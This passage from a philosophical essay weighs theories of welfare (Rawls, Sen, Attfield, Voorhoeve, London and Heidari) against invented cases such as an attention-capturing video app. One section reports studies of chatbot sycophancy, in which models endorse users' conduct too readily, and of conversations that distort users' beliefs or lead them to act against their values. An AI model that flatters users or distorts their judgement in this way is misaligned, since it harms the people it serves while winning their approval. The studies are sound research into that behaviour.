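The numbers are invented. They show the value of the person's life out of 10, first without the technology and then with it, judged by her earlier or later preferences. The two columns use different scales, as with Paul the artist and Paul the banker, so only the direction of each change matters.

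The woman with the video app would once have been dismayed to learn that she would give up reading, but she is now glad she did. Her income, rights and opportunities are the same as before, so she is no better or worse off on either version of Rawls's measure. We can't apply Attfield's capacity-based measure without knowing what has happened to her abilities. If she can still follow a long argument and think about whether she likes what she has become, she has lost nothing essential and is happier, so on his account the app has probably done her good.

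The music service is harmless or slightly good on all the measures. This is a useful check, because a measure that showed a serious loss here would also count nearly every change of taste as harmful.

The employee is worse off by the preferences he held both before and after the training, because he would rather have spent the time on something else. Rawls's index stays the same unless the new skill brings him a better job. On Attfield's measure he is better off, since reasoning is an essential capacity, although any unhappiness the program caused counts against this. A defender of informed preferences could say that he underestimates how useful clear reasoning will be. But if he understands this and still doesn't care, Attfield must hold that he has gained something he sees no value in.

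The phone assistant's users enjoy the convenience and no longer miss the liberties they have lost, so they are slightly better off by their later preferences. Both of Rawls's accounts treat the new laws as a loss, though the 1971 account does so only if liberty is still on its list. Attfield's measure shows little immediate change because the users can still reason and reflect, but it will show more if the laws stop people from directing their own lives.

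Before the government acted, neither version of Rawls's index of primary goods would have shown any loss, because everyone still had the same legal rights. But the danger had already begun when people stopped caring about those rights. Rawls has a reason to worry at that stage, since he thinks just institutions last only if citizens have a sense of justice.

### Means and abilities

In his later work, Rawls, like Attfield, gives special importance to people's power to revise their ends. Rawls includes it among the moral powers, and Attfield calls it self-creation. Both could object to an app that made its user unable to question her habits, however contented she was, but only Attfield's measure would record the loss of that power.

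If a town keeps its library, free press and schools while most residents gradually lose the ability to follow a newspaper article, Attfield's measure falls as they lose it. Rawls's index doesn't fall, at least until their incomes do, because the residents still have the same means as before.

Attfield also counts many capacities that have little to do with citizenship. Someone who slowly damages his hearing with loud headphones can still vote, work and change his mind about religion, but Attfield counts the damage as a loss in itself because hearing is part of human flourishing. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls health, vigour, intelligence and imagination natural goods and leaves them out of his comparison because institutions influence them only indirectly.

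For the same reason, Rawls's index doesn't measure abilities that people have but don't use. Attfield counts the employee's new skill at reasoning even if the employee never uses it again, while Rawls counts it only if it affects the employee's income or position. Rawls has a good reason for leaving such abilities out, since he wants a measure that citizens can share while disagreeing about how to live, and they would find it harder to agree on a long list of valuable capacities. But anyone who wants to know what a product has done to its users needs some of the information he leaves out.

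### Equal means and unequal resistance

Amartya Sen's best-known objection to primary goods is that people with equal means can have very unequal opportunities. In his 1979 lecture, he pointed out that people's needs vary with their health, temperament, body size and location.

Writers on capability call these differences conversion factors, because they affect how well a person can convert means into a life she values. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) describes three kinds: personal factors such as metabolism and reading skill, social factors such as customs and hierarchies, and environmental factors such as climate and location. A bicycle greatly extends what someone in the Netherlands can do but is of little use in a desert without roads.

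London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, express the idea in a formula that builds on Sen's notation:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* stands for a person's resources, *c* for her characteristics and *s* for conditions in her society. The function *f* is how she chooses to use her resources, and *b* is what she manages to do and be as a result. Two people with the same *x* can have quite different lives within reach if they differ in *c* or *s*.

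Suppose Nora and Daniel earn the same salary, have the same rights and own the same phone. Both have four free hours each evening, and both would like to learn Italian. Nora watches clips for half an hour and then opens her textbook. Daniel means to do the same, but the app has learned which clips he finds hard to stop watching, and he usually keeps watching until eleven o'clock. Rawls's index gives them the same score, but on Sen's view Daniel has less real opportunity to learn Italian.

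The formula also shows how a persuasive system differs from a bicycle, which doesn't change to suit its rider's weaknesses. The app's recommendations depend partly on *c*, so Daniel's low resistance affects both what he can do with the app and what it offers him.

Rawls replies to Sen in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He accepts that people's abilities differ, but asks whether the differences leave anyone below the minimum needed to be a fully cooperating member of society. Above that minimum, differences in ability don't entitle people to extra resources, provided that everyone has fair equality of opportunity. If illness or an accident leaves someone below the minimum, society should provide medical care to restore their abilities where possible. Legislators can decide how much care to provide once they know how common such misfortunes are. Rawls also says that his theory does take capabilities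 into account, because he chose the primary goods by asking what people with the moral powers need.

If Daniel can no longer hold down a job or think about what he is doing, he has probably fallen below the minimum, and Rawls would treat his condition as a medical need. But many people like Daniel keep their jobs and function well enough. Rawls would give them no more income than Nora, which seems right, since more money wouldn't get Daniel to read his textbook. London and Heidari note that we always have to ask whether to help people by adding resources, improving their characteristics or changing their society. A setting that turned off the app at eight o'clock might help Daniel more than any of the goods on Rawls's list.

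Rawls's approach also protects people's privacy, because a government can work out shares of primary goods from public facts. To compare Nora's and Daniel's real opportunities, a government would need to know how easily each of them gives in to temptation. The app's owner may already know this, but few people would want the state to know it.

This is a strong reason not to base everyone's income on their capabilities. It is a weaker reason not to use capabilities to assess a product, because researchers can study volunteers. If people like Daniel did much worse with the app than people like Nora, that would be worth knowing even if nobody owed either of them compensation.

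### Voorhoeve's list of recognised goods

Voorhoeve ends his case against preference satisfaction by suggesting a middle course, a public measure of welfare built from goods that people with different values can all recognise as generally important to a good life. Some are broad enough for people to achieve in their own ways, such as satisfying work, a good life with family and friends, developing their abilities and succeeding in the projects that matter most to them. He also includes health, leisure and wealth, and whatever helps people keep or develop the values and tastes they want.

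Paul the artist and Paul the banker could both accept this list. They disagree about whether painting or banking is the better life, but each wants to succeed at what he does and to have good health and friends. An assessor could compare their lives without deciding which of them is right.

The list captures more of the video app's effects than primary goods do. If the woman's music group has disbanded, she has lost some of the life she wanted with her friends. If she has stopped developing her understanding of history, that is also a loss. The assessor would weigh these losses against her enjoyment of her leisure. The list also partly supports the firm's training program because the program develops a capacity, though the employee's low opinion of it counts against it under job satisfaction.

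The item about keeping the values one wants is harder to apply, because the woman's answer depends on when we ask. It is better to look for conditions that would help either version of her, such as time to reflect and some control over what the app shows. This brings the item close to self-creation.

Critics usually object that such lists apply the same goods and weights to everyone, and so fail to respect each person's view of her own life. Voorhoeve replies that this objection assumes preference satisfaction would do better. But preference satisfaction can't fully respect the views of both Pauls, so a shared list may respect people's views as much as any public measure can. The reply is reasonable, though one measure could still respect people's views more than another.

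Voorhoeve's list also depends on what people recognise as valuable, which technology can change across a whole society. If nearly all the phone assistant's users came to regard privacy as pointless, an assessor would find it hard to keep privacy on a list of widely recognised goods. The list works better when people differ from one another, or when one person changes over time, than when a change affects everyone.

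### Approval and judgement in conversations with chatbots

Research on chatbots suggests that people often don't dislike technologies that impair their judgement, so their later preferences may not reveal the impairment.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. They found that, across 11 language models, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

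They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, preprint, 2025).

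After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Yet participants in the three experiments rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live study, they also rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13 per cent higher.

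Some participants read a reply labelled as a person's, while others read the same reply labelled as an AI system's. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but it influenced them just as much. This matters for informed-preference accounts because it suggests that people can know their adviser is a machine, and even be sceptical of it, without becoming harder to sway. The effects held after the researchers allowed for age, personality and other traits. They were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, so resistance seems to vary.

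Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people humbler. They say participants often took neutral replies as approval, which would have made a neutral group hard to create. In the live study, nobody independently judged who had been right in the original conflict, so some participants may have had good reason to feel more confident. The experiments show that users can prefer an adviser that makes them more sure of themselves and less willing to make amends. But they measured people's intentions just after one exchange, and they don't show that anyone lost the ability to judge.

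In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in real conversations. They count a person as disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mainly measured whether a conversation could have one of these effects.

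The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, as when a chatbot confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

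They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and then said the words didn't sound like them. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

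Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, often because the users regretted what they had done. But ratings were above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A measure based on users' approval can detect harm that users notice, but it will miss much of the harm they don't notice.

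These findings need some caution. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the results may not apply to other chatbots. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who choose to rate conversations may also not be typical users. More than 95 per cent of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale this isn't a very demanding test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

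They also allow that some people may simply like to defer to others. A defender of preference satisfaction could say that if someone wants a chatbot to choose her words and has thought it over, letting it do so is good for her. Attfield would ask whether she could still find her own words if she wanted to.

The study doesn't settle that question, because its definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to people in a particular situation rather than what they are able to do. By this definition, someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. The definition also takes the user's own values as its standard. If months of conversation with a chatbot changed those values, the researchers would have to decide whether the old or the new ones were authentic, which is the same problem preference-based measures face.

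### A minimum for everyone and a life plan for each

London and Heidari combine an objective minimum with a person's own values to determine when an AI system truly assists her rather than giving her a trivial benefit. They begin with all the ways of living open to her, given her resources, characteristics and society. They then ask which of these keep her above a minimum level of Nussbaum's central capabilities, such as bodily health, practical reason and control over her environment.

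They also measure how well each way of living serves her considered goals. They score the goals separately, so one way of living is better than another only if it serves every goal at least as well and at least one goal better. Her best ways of living are those with no better alternative available.

An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if it leaves the person at least one way of living above the minimum and, for each of her best lives, still leaves her one that is at least as good by her own values. It assists her only if it also improves her central capabilities or the best lives open to her. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone adds an option, but for most people it improves neither.

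Suppose the woman with the video app has two main goals, understanding history and spending time with friends. Suppose also that a life with plenty of reading scores 8 for history and 4 for friendship, while a life built around her music group scores 3 and 9. Neither life scores higher on both goals, so both are among her best lives. If the group breaks up because its members are all watching clips, the condition about best lives fails, because she loses the life that scores 3 and 9 and nothing as good for both goals replaces it. The condition also fails if she can no longer concentrate, because she loses the life with plenty of reading.

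If she has only lost interest, both lives are still open to her and the app breaks no condition. But it is then hard to tell from the model whether the app has helped her, because London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. The app may have improved her life plan if judged by her new values, but added nothing important if judged by her old ones. London and Heidari do distinguish considered values from passing desires, so their model can account for people who watch until midnight and wish they hadn't.

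It also applies clearly to the other cases. The new laws would probably take the phone assistant's users below the minimum for control over their environment, which is impermissible whatever they now want. The employee is presumably above every minimum already, and above the minimums London and Heidari generally judge benefits by a person's own life plan. They would therefore agree with him, against Attfield, that a skill with no place in his plans is not a meaningful benefit.

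In the August 2026 preprint, Ruan uses similar ideas to propose a measure for a whole economy in a possible future where artificial general intelligence does much of the work people now do with their minds. Ruan's "Flourishing Value Theory" defines the value of a product or policy as what it adds to people's and communities' lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Prices and profits remain useful signals, but they don't define value. The theory also accounts for how the gains are distributed and for social and environmental limits.

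A large gain in one respect can't make up for a fall below a critical threshold in another. If the phone assistant made everyone richer but left them unable to govern their own lives, the result could therefore count as a failure under the theory. Because the theory emphasizes distribution, it also matters that Nora copes with the video app much better than Daniel, a difference that an average across all users would hide.

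Ruan deliberately gives no formula. Anyone applying the theory would first have to choose its dimensions, thresholds, time horizon and rule for distributing gains, and a legitimate way to make these choices. Any of them could affect whether the video app creates value. For example, the woman's enjoyment might be the main effect over a month, but whether she can still read a difficult book might matter more over ten years.

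## Objections about which capacities count and why they are good

Ruan leaves others to choose which dimensions of flourishing to count. Under Attfield's test, a capacity counts if a species whose members mostly lacked it would not be the human species we know. This gives an assessor grounds to include reasoning and leave out a taste for books. But the test is useful only if it picks out the right capacities and if passing it is related to what is good for people.

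### Whether species have essences

When Attfield first published on the subject in 1974, many philosophers followed Wittgenstein in denying that general words have necessary and sufficient conditions. No single feature makes something a game, and perhaps none makes someone human. Biology gives another reason to doubt that there is a human essence, since the members of a species vary and species change over time. One reviewer remarked that Attfield was an essentialist and the reviewer was not, and seemed to treat this as a decisive objection.

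Attfield replies that some kinds of thing clearly do have essential properties. A cube, for example, must have six square faces. For everyday objects, he suggests that an essential property can include alternatives, so that a chair must have four legs, or six, or in some cases three. This isn't very convincing, because anyone who came across a chair on a single post could add it to the alternatives, and a list that grows with every new case doesn't tell us what a chair has to be.

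Attfield's better reply is that he claimed less than his critics thought. His test applies to species, not individuals, and one can accept without believing in a hidden human essence that a species lacking most of these capacities would not be recognisably human. He now admits that it may have been "strategically foolish" to make essentialist claims at all.

Crisp, in *Perfectionism and Hedonism*, objects that the features zoologists use to classify animals seem to have little to do with how well the animals live. Attfield had written that creatures resembling pigs, but equipped to fly instead of walk, would not be pigs. Crisp replies that if these animals could mate with ordinary pigs and produce flying offspring, we might well call them a species of pig. If they couldn't interbreed with pigs and had an odd number of toes, they would belong to a different order of mammals. But it would be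 strange to need one account of flourishing for even-toed hoofed animals and another for odd-toed ones.

Attfield can leave classification to zoologists and base his test on what we would recognise as a human way of life. The test then depends on how we think about human beings, which people may disagree about. He also loses some of his claimed advantage over Sen and Nussbaum, who he thinks have no comparable argument for choosing which powers matter. The objection does not defeat his theory, but the test has less authority than the word "essential" suggests.

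### Feldman's criticism and disability

The definition Feldman criticised referred to more or less genetically uniform populations, so untypical groups such as the blind islanders were a problem for it. Attfield calls Feldman's review by far the most devastating his 1987 book received.

The 1995 revision, which looks at the whole species, answers Feldman's objection but may still be unfair to disabled people, because one can regard someone as fully human and still think her life goes worse. Suppose again that there are ten essential capacities and that eight are enough for flourishing. A blind woman with the other nine flourishes, and so does her sighted neighbour, who has all ten. But a measure of welfare must also register changes above the threshold, or it would ignore damage to someone's hearing whenever he had enough other capacities left. It would then give the neighbour ten and the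 blind woman nine, even if their lives were otherwise equally good.

Many disabled people would reject that ranking. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability makes someone different but does not by itself make her worse off. She accepts that disabled people may miss some goods, but denies that this makes their lives worse overall, because a disability can also make other goods available. Attfield's list includes what the blind woman lacks, but it leaves out anything she may have gained unless that is an improvement in another essential capacity.

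Attfield could narrow the gap by describing the capacities more generally. A deaf person who signs exercises the capacity for linguistic communication as fully as someone who speaks. Attfield names sight, hearing and taste separately, but he could treat perception as one capacity that people exercise in different ways. Bradford (2016), in *Problems for Perfectionism*, goes further and treats the senses as useful for well-being but not part of it. On that view, blindness lowers a person's welfare only through its effects, such as being unable to read a street sign, and a talking map can remove some of those effects.

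Severe cognitive disability is a more difficult case. A person who will never reason about what to believe or direct her own life may lack so many of these capacities that, on Attfield's view, she is not flourishing, however contented she is. Dorsey (2024), in *Prudential Perfectionism*, suggests that a different standard applies to infants and to cognitively impaired people who can't form values, though he leaves open what that standard is. This avoids judging people by a standard they could never meet, but some will object to putting them in a separate category.

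An assessor of technology can avoid most of these comparisons by comparing each user only with how that user would have been without the product. She can say that loud headphones have harmed a man's hearing without saying anything about people deaf since birth. Products that add abilities are harder cases. If an implant gave hearing to a deaf man who was happy in a signing community and had never wanted to hear, Attfield's measure would record a gain.

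### Hamburgers, newspapers and levels of description

In a 1997 book on education and work, John White tries to refute Attfield's theory by showing that it has absurd consequences. If the capacity for meaningful work is essential to humans, White argues, then so are the capacities to eat hamburgers and to read *The Sun*, a British tabloid. Nobody needs those capacities to live well, so he doubts that flourishing involves being able to exercise our essential capacities. He also finds it hard to see how it would harm people never to watch the television show *Blind Date* or play the National Lottery.

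Attfield replies that nobody could eat a hamburger before hamburgers existed, so if White were right, there would have been no human beings before the twentieth century. An activity's popularity doesn't matter either. Even if everyone on earth watched *Blind Date*, nobody would seriously suggest that we would stop being human when the programme ended.

This, together with Attfield's distinction between generic and specific capacities, answers White's examples, but it leaves open how generically we should describe a capacity. Suppose a driver has relied on satellite navigation for ten years and can no longer cross his own city without it. The ability he has lost isn't essential if we describe it as using a paper map, but it probably is if we describe it as finding his way around, since a species that couldn't do that would be very unlike us. But if the relevant capacity is practical reasoning,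 he has lost very little, because he still plans his day and manages his money.

The firm that makes the software would prefer the broadest description, since few products destroy anyone's practical reasoning, while its critics would prefer a narrower one. Attfield's test rules out the narrowest descriptions but gives no way to choose among the others.

An assessor can leave less room for convenient choices by settling the descriptions before she examines the product. She can also test a generic capacity through several specific tasks. For example, she might check whether the woman with the video app can follow an argument in a book, a lecture and a conversation. If the woman struggles with all three, her loss is probably general. But the assessor still has to decide which tasks to include, and Attfield's definition offers little guidance on that.

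White and Attfield also disagree about whether work belongs in a good life. White thinks work is desirable only when it reflects the worker's central goals and that people should otherwise avoid it, so he wants education to prepare them for lives of leisure. Attfield's definition of meaningful work has no such condition. He points out that White accepts that people can't flourish without linguistic communication, and argues that the same reasoning should extend to autonomy, self-creation and meaningful work.

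White could answer that each capacity needs its own defence. A person without language is cut off from almost everything else in human life, which isn't obviously true of a person without work. Crisp similarly says it is just as plausible to call humans naturally inclined to rest and amusement. But Attfield doesn't have to choose between work and rest, because a species that never rested or played would also be hard to recognise as human.

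The dispute seems even smaller because Attfield defines work broadly. By his definition, a retired electrician who restores old radios is doing meaningful work, although nobody pays her. His argument therefore supports giving people the chance to do something skilled and productive. It supports full employment only if most people can't get that chance without a paid job. A society with few jobs but plenty of free time and good workshops might satisfy both philosophers.

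### The capacity to do harm

Oberdiek (1989), in *Review of "A Theory of Value and Obligation" by R. Attfield*, ends his list of Attfield's human capacities with "evil" and finds the concession troubling. Harming others is so common, and draws on such basic abilities, that the capacity for it seems to pass Attfield's test for which capacities count. Oberdiek notes that Attfield tries to limit the problem by saying that his principle "concerns only the ability to exercise various powers".

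Attfield could also have used the distinction he later used against White. A torturer relies on strength, planning and an understanding of what other people feel, much as a good nurse does. Torture is then one use of these generic capacities, just as eating hamburgers is one form of eating. People are better off for having these capacities, and how they ought to use them is a moral question.

Attfield's own reply, that flourishing requires only the ability, awkwardly implies that a man who could think, make things and keep friends, but does none of these for forty years, may flourish as much as someone who does them all. Ferdman, by contrast, holds that having a capacity is not enough, and that people flourish by using it competently to produce something worthwhile.

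In places, Attfield seems to agree with her. He says that people who suffer a great deal may still flourish if they have been exercising their capacities for art or philosophy, and mentions Wittgenstein. We would find it much harder to believe that Wittgenstein had a good life if he had been able to do philosophy but had never done any. Attfield also counts exercising autonomy and practical reason among people's basic needs.

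If exercising capacities matters, the problem of harm returns, because a clever fraudster uses his reason and creativity every day. Ferdman's condition about worthwhile results would presumably exclude fraud, but to apply it we must already know which results are worthwhile. It is simpler for a measure of welfare to allow that fraud may benefit the fraudster in some ways. Attfield's consequentialism can still condemn the fraud for what it does to the victims.

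The existence of harmful capacities is therefore not a serious objection to Attfield's list, but his reply to that objection makes it harder for him to say that exercising a capacity is valuable.

A measure that counted the exercise of capacities as well as their possession would still leave out success. In *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein points out that people can exercise their capacities well and fail through bad luck. A careful thinker may reach a false conclusion because her evidence is misleading. She has used her reason as well as someone who reaches the truth, yet most people think knowledge is better than false belief. A system that deceived its users with convincing forgeries might therefore leave them as able and active as before, so Attfield would have to object to it on the separate ground that people have an interest in true beliefs.

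### Needs as means and needs as parts of a good life

Brink proposed treating what people need as flexible assets in order to resolve a tension in Attfield's theory. Attfield classed things as different as food, health and autonomy as basic needs, so it was unclear whether basic needs are valuable in themselves or only for what they make possible.

Attfield accepts the proposal only for needs such as food and shelter, because he thinks autonomy and practical reason are conceptually necessary for living well as a human being. He thinks health has both kinds of value. The word "need" causes some of the difficulty. Attfield quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that an organism needs an environment if it won't flourish without it. People need both dinner and autonomy in this sense, so we can't use the remark to tell which of them is part of flourishing.

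A more helpful question is whether a substitute would do. A machine can cook someone's dinner but can't meet her need to make her own decisions, and perception falls somewhere in between. Suppose a device told a blind woman everything she could have learned by looking. Attfield would say she still lacked part of flourishing, but if the senses matter only as means, as Bradford thinks, she might lack nothing. Anyone who loves paintings may side with Attfield, though perhaps only because looking at them is enjoyable. Attfield's answer to Brink is more convincing for autonomy and practical reason than for sight or movement, and an assessor should be more willing to accept technological substitutes for sight and movement.

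### From "essential to humans" to "good for this person"

Even a perfect list of essential capacities would not show that having them benefits anyone. Crisp observes that a plant can be an outstanding example of its kind without this being good for the plant. He imagines a soul in heaven choosing between ten years as an oyster, with mild and constant pleasure, and a plant's life of any length. He thinks many people would choose the oyster because plants have no experiences.

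Crisp also describes a novelist who writes a great book, perhaps out of a sense of duty, and enjoys neither the writing nor the praise. Her life shows some important human capacities, but Crisp doubts that it is good for her. Attfield can partly agree, since he thinks flourishing requires some happiness. But then he must accept that capacities are not the whole of welfare, and he still has to explain why they are any part of it.

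von Kriegstein sets out what a perfectionist theory needs if it is to derive people's good from their nature. It needs the principle that developing and exercising central human capacities is good for people, and an account of which capacities are central. This account can't rely on judgements about which capacities are good, or the argument will be circular.

Critics doubt that anyone can meet this condition. In *Essence and perfection*, Kitcher (1999) argues against Hurka that objective theories of the good have to offer a certain kind of explanation, and that they fail when they offer it. The usual counterexamples are properties that seem characteristic of humans but not especially valuable. Bernard Williams mentioned having sex without regard to season and starting fires, and Crisp adds the capacity to age and die. Attfield could exclude ageing because it happens to people rather than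 being something they do, but the same reasoning would exclude growth, which is on his list.

Dorsey took this objection further in earlier work. As von Kriegstein explains, Dorsey thinks that no account of human nature, however convincing, would change our minds about what is good for people. Suppose scientists showed that the capacity to suffer hypothermia was central to being human. We would look for another account of human nature or give up the principle before we recommended hypothermia. If we always protect our views about welfare in this way, they are not based on human nature.

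Bradford defends perfectionism against this argument by saying that hypothermia would almost certainly not be on the list, largely because it leads to death and so conflicts with other capacities. This reason doesn't depend on a theory of value, since people who freeze to death plainly can no longer reason or walk. But she also relies on the fact that the list is meant to describe a good life, which brings back the worry about circularity. Her reply also doesn't rule out harmless examples like Williams's, since having sex in every season doesn't prevent people from reasoning.

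Bradford accepts that perfectionists face what she calls a "deep problem" of explaining why developing the human essence is valuable at all. She replies that every theory of welfare has to explain why the things it counts as good matter. This is fair, but the explanation is easier for some theories than for others. A person who is enjoying herself rarely wonders why enjoyment is good for her, but she might reasonably wonder why she should care about resembling a typical member of her species.

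Attfield supports the step from capacities to welfare mainly by arguing that an account of well-being that left out movement or perception would soon seem deficient. This resembles what von Kriegstein calls an indirect argument, which defends a principle by pointing to its attractive results. Such arguments carry less weight if the theorist has adjusted the theory to get those results. Crisp suspects that perfectionists do this, and notes that many philosophers have concluded that philosophy is part of human nature.

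Dorsey gives the example of P. G. Wodehouse's character Bertie Wooster, who spends a restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon seems good for Bertie, though he exercises no capacity that perfectionists usually care about. Attfield can explain this more easily than some perfectionists, because he doesn't try to derive everything good from capacities and can also count Bertie's happiness.

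Attfield also defends autonomy by appealing to most people's refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine. Crisp suggests a different explanation for this refusal. Hunter-gatherers who brought back more food probably won esteem in their groups, so people may have come to value achievement for its own sake because doing so made their lives more enjoyable. This is speculative, and the same kind of explanation could undermine hedonism, since animals that enjoyed eating were also more likely to survive. But it does weaken the refusal as evidence for autonomy.

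In his 2024 article, Dorsey asks why a person's good should depend on her being human, since she is also many other things. He imagines that Neanderthals had survived and lived among us, with human friends and the same intelligence and command of language as ours. He thinks it would be absurd if welfare were something fundamentally different for them because of their species. Attfield could reply that essential capacities don't have to be distinctive, so reasoning and perception would count as essential for both species. This gives the right results, but if reasoning benefits humans and Neanderthals for the same reason, that reason can't be that it is essential to being human.

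Dorsey proposes instead that the capacity to value things is what matters about people. On this view, a person flourishes when her values for her own life are coherent, and perhaps worth having, and she gets what she values. This connects her good with what she cares about, but it brings back the problem of changing preferences. Dorsey requires her values to be coherent only at a given time, so someone who wanted to be a trombonist at school and later wants to be a philosopher may value things well throughout.

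The values of the woman with the video app may likewise have been coherent both when she loved history and after she came to love clips. If so, Dorsey's theory gives no reason to think the app has harmed her, unless books are more worth valuing than clips, and he takes no position on whether some things are more worth valuing than others. Attfield's theory has a weaker foundation, but it directs an assessor beyond her present values to whether she can still concentrate and reconsider. She needs those abilities to find out whether she should keep her values, old or new, and that is a better reason to care about the abilities than their being essential to the species.

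## Objections about personal authority, paternalism and weighting

On Attfield's account, the employee whose firm trained him to find flaws in arguments is better off, even though he knows what he has gained and sees no value in it. Many philosophers think this account is mistaken about who has final authority to judge a person's welfare.

### Alienation

Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that whatever is good for a person in itself must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive if he were rational and aware. A view of welfare without this connection would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo notes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that many philosophers think this remark expresses something true but agree little on how to interpret it. It could mean that a person must enjoy what is good for her, that she must want it,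 or only that she would see some appeal in it if she understood it.

L. W. Sumner gives a more demanding version of the objection in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). Like Crisp, he distinguishes being a fine specimen of one's kind from having a life that goes well for oneself. He argues that a list of excellences describes only the first, and that any description of the second must include the person's own point of view. He holds that people are well off when they are happy with their lives, provided that their happiness is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous.

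Attfield can meet Railton's condition in most cases, because nearly everyone sees some appeal in being able to perceive, move and think. Two exceptions are the employee and the contented deaf man whose implant gives him hearing he never wanted, because neither can see any appeal in the ability he gained.

The objection also has some force against defenders of preference satisfaction. Fumagalli (2022) explains in *Preferences versus opportunities* that a preference counts as satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction. A depressed man may get everything he prefers and feel no connection with any of it. Alwood (2023) argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory has to allow for people who are alienated from their own well-being. The objection is therefore less damaging to Attfield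 in particular, but this doesn't show that the training has done the employee any good.

### Endorsement that a product has produced

The alienation objection tests theories of welfare against people's attitudes, so a product that changes those attitudes can change the result.

Suppose the woman with the video app can no longer follow a long argument, and she knows this and doesn't mind. If something is good for her only if it appeals to her as she is now, she has lost nothing. But the ability did appeal to her a year ago, and by the values she had then, the loss is serious. Requiring her to be rational and aware doesn't settle which values to use, because equally rational and well-informed people can have different values, as the two Pauls show. If only her current values count, a firm could escape criticism by removing its users' interest in an ability along with the ability itself.

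Sumner can answer with his condition of autonomy, which he included because he doesn't want to take the satisfaction of people who have adapted to deprivation at face value. He could treat satisfaction engineered by an app the same way. But to apply the condition, an assessor must find out whether the woman can still reflect critically on her life, which is much the same as asking about her capacity for self-creation. Sumner therefore needs one of the capacities on Attfield's list, though he treats it as a condition for trusting her verdict and Attfield treats it as part of her welfare.

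Some views that make welfare depend on people's attitudes can also avoid counting manufactured endorsement as a benefit, without listing any capacities. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay on an online forum, describes "preference-affecting" views, which favour satisfying the preferences people already have but are neutral about creating new preferences in order to satisfy them. On such a view, the woman's new love of clips can't make up for the damage to her love of history. But the view would also give no weight to a child's new love of music, unless it served something she already wanted.

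The alienation objection is strongest where nobody has interfered with the person's attitudes. The employee disliked the training before, during and after it, so it is hard to see from whose point of view the new skill benefits him. But the product that caused the woman's loss also made her indifferent to it. An assessor could reasonably treat the two cases differently, counting a gain only if the person sees some value in it at some point, and counting a loss if she valued the ability before the product changed her.

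This rule fails for children. A boy who has used the app since he was four may never have learned to concentrate, and so may never have valued concentration. In that case, he has no earlier preference for it that we could consult. To say that he is missing something, we have to either appeal to what he would have found attractive if he had developed the ability, or accept that some things are good for people who will never care about them.

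### Requiring both a real good and the person's endorsement

Hybrid theories of welfare hold that something benefits a person only if it is worth having and she endorses it. The Hastings Center's *Flourishing for All*, an essay on disability, similarly describes flourishing as exercising whatever capacities we have in ways we find meaningful. This description also avoids ranking people by how many capacities they have.

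Attfield's theory includes attitudes by counting some happiness as a further part of flourishing, but it doesn't make the value of each capacity depend on whether its owner cares about it.

A hybrid theory gives the employee the answer he would expect. It also limits how much a firm can improve people's welfare by changing their attitudes. If a pill makes Paul delighted with being poor and unknown, a hybrid theorist can deny that this helps him much, because there is little of value for him to endorse.

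We can model how such a theory treats lost abilities by scoring an ability 1 if the person has it and 0 if not, scoring her endorsement of it the same way, and multiplying the two. Before the app, the woman could concentrate and valued being able to, so she scored 1 × 1 = 1. If she loses both the ability and her interest in it, her score falls to 0, so the theory counts this as a decline even though she has no complaint. But if she loses only her interest and can still concentrate perfectly well, her score is 1 × 0, which is also 0. The hybrid theory therefore doesn't distinguish these outcomes, and restoring the ability of a person who no longer cares about it doesn't raise her score.

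Those are the cases an assessor most needs to distinguish, because a woman who can still concentrate may take up history again next year. Recording abilities and attitudes separately is probably better than multiplying them. The assessor can then say that the employee has a skill he doesn't want, without claiming that his life has gone better overall.

### Judging and interfering

Someone can conclude that the video app has harmed the woman and still oppose taking it away from her. Similarly, a doctor can tell a patient that smoking is ruining his lungs without having any right to lock up his cigarettes.

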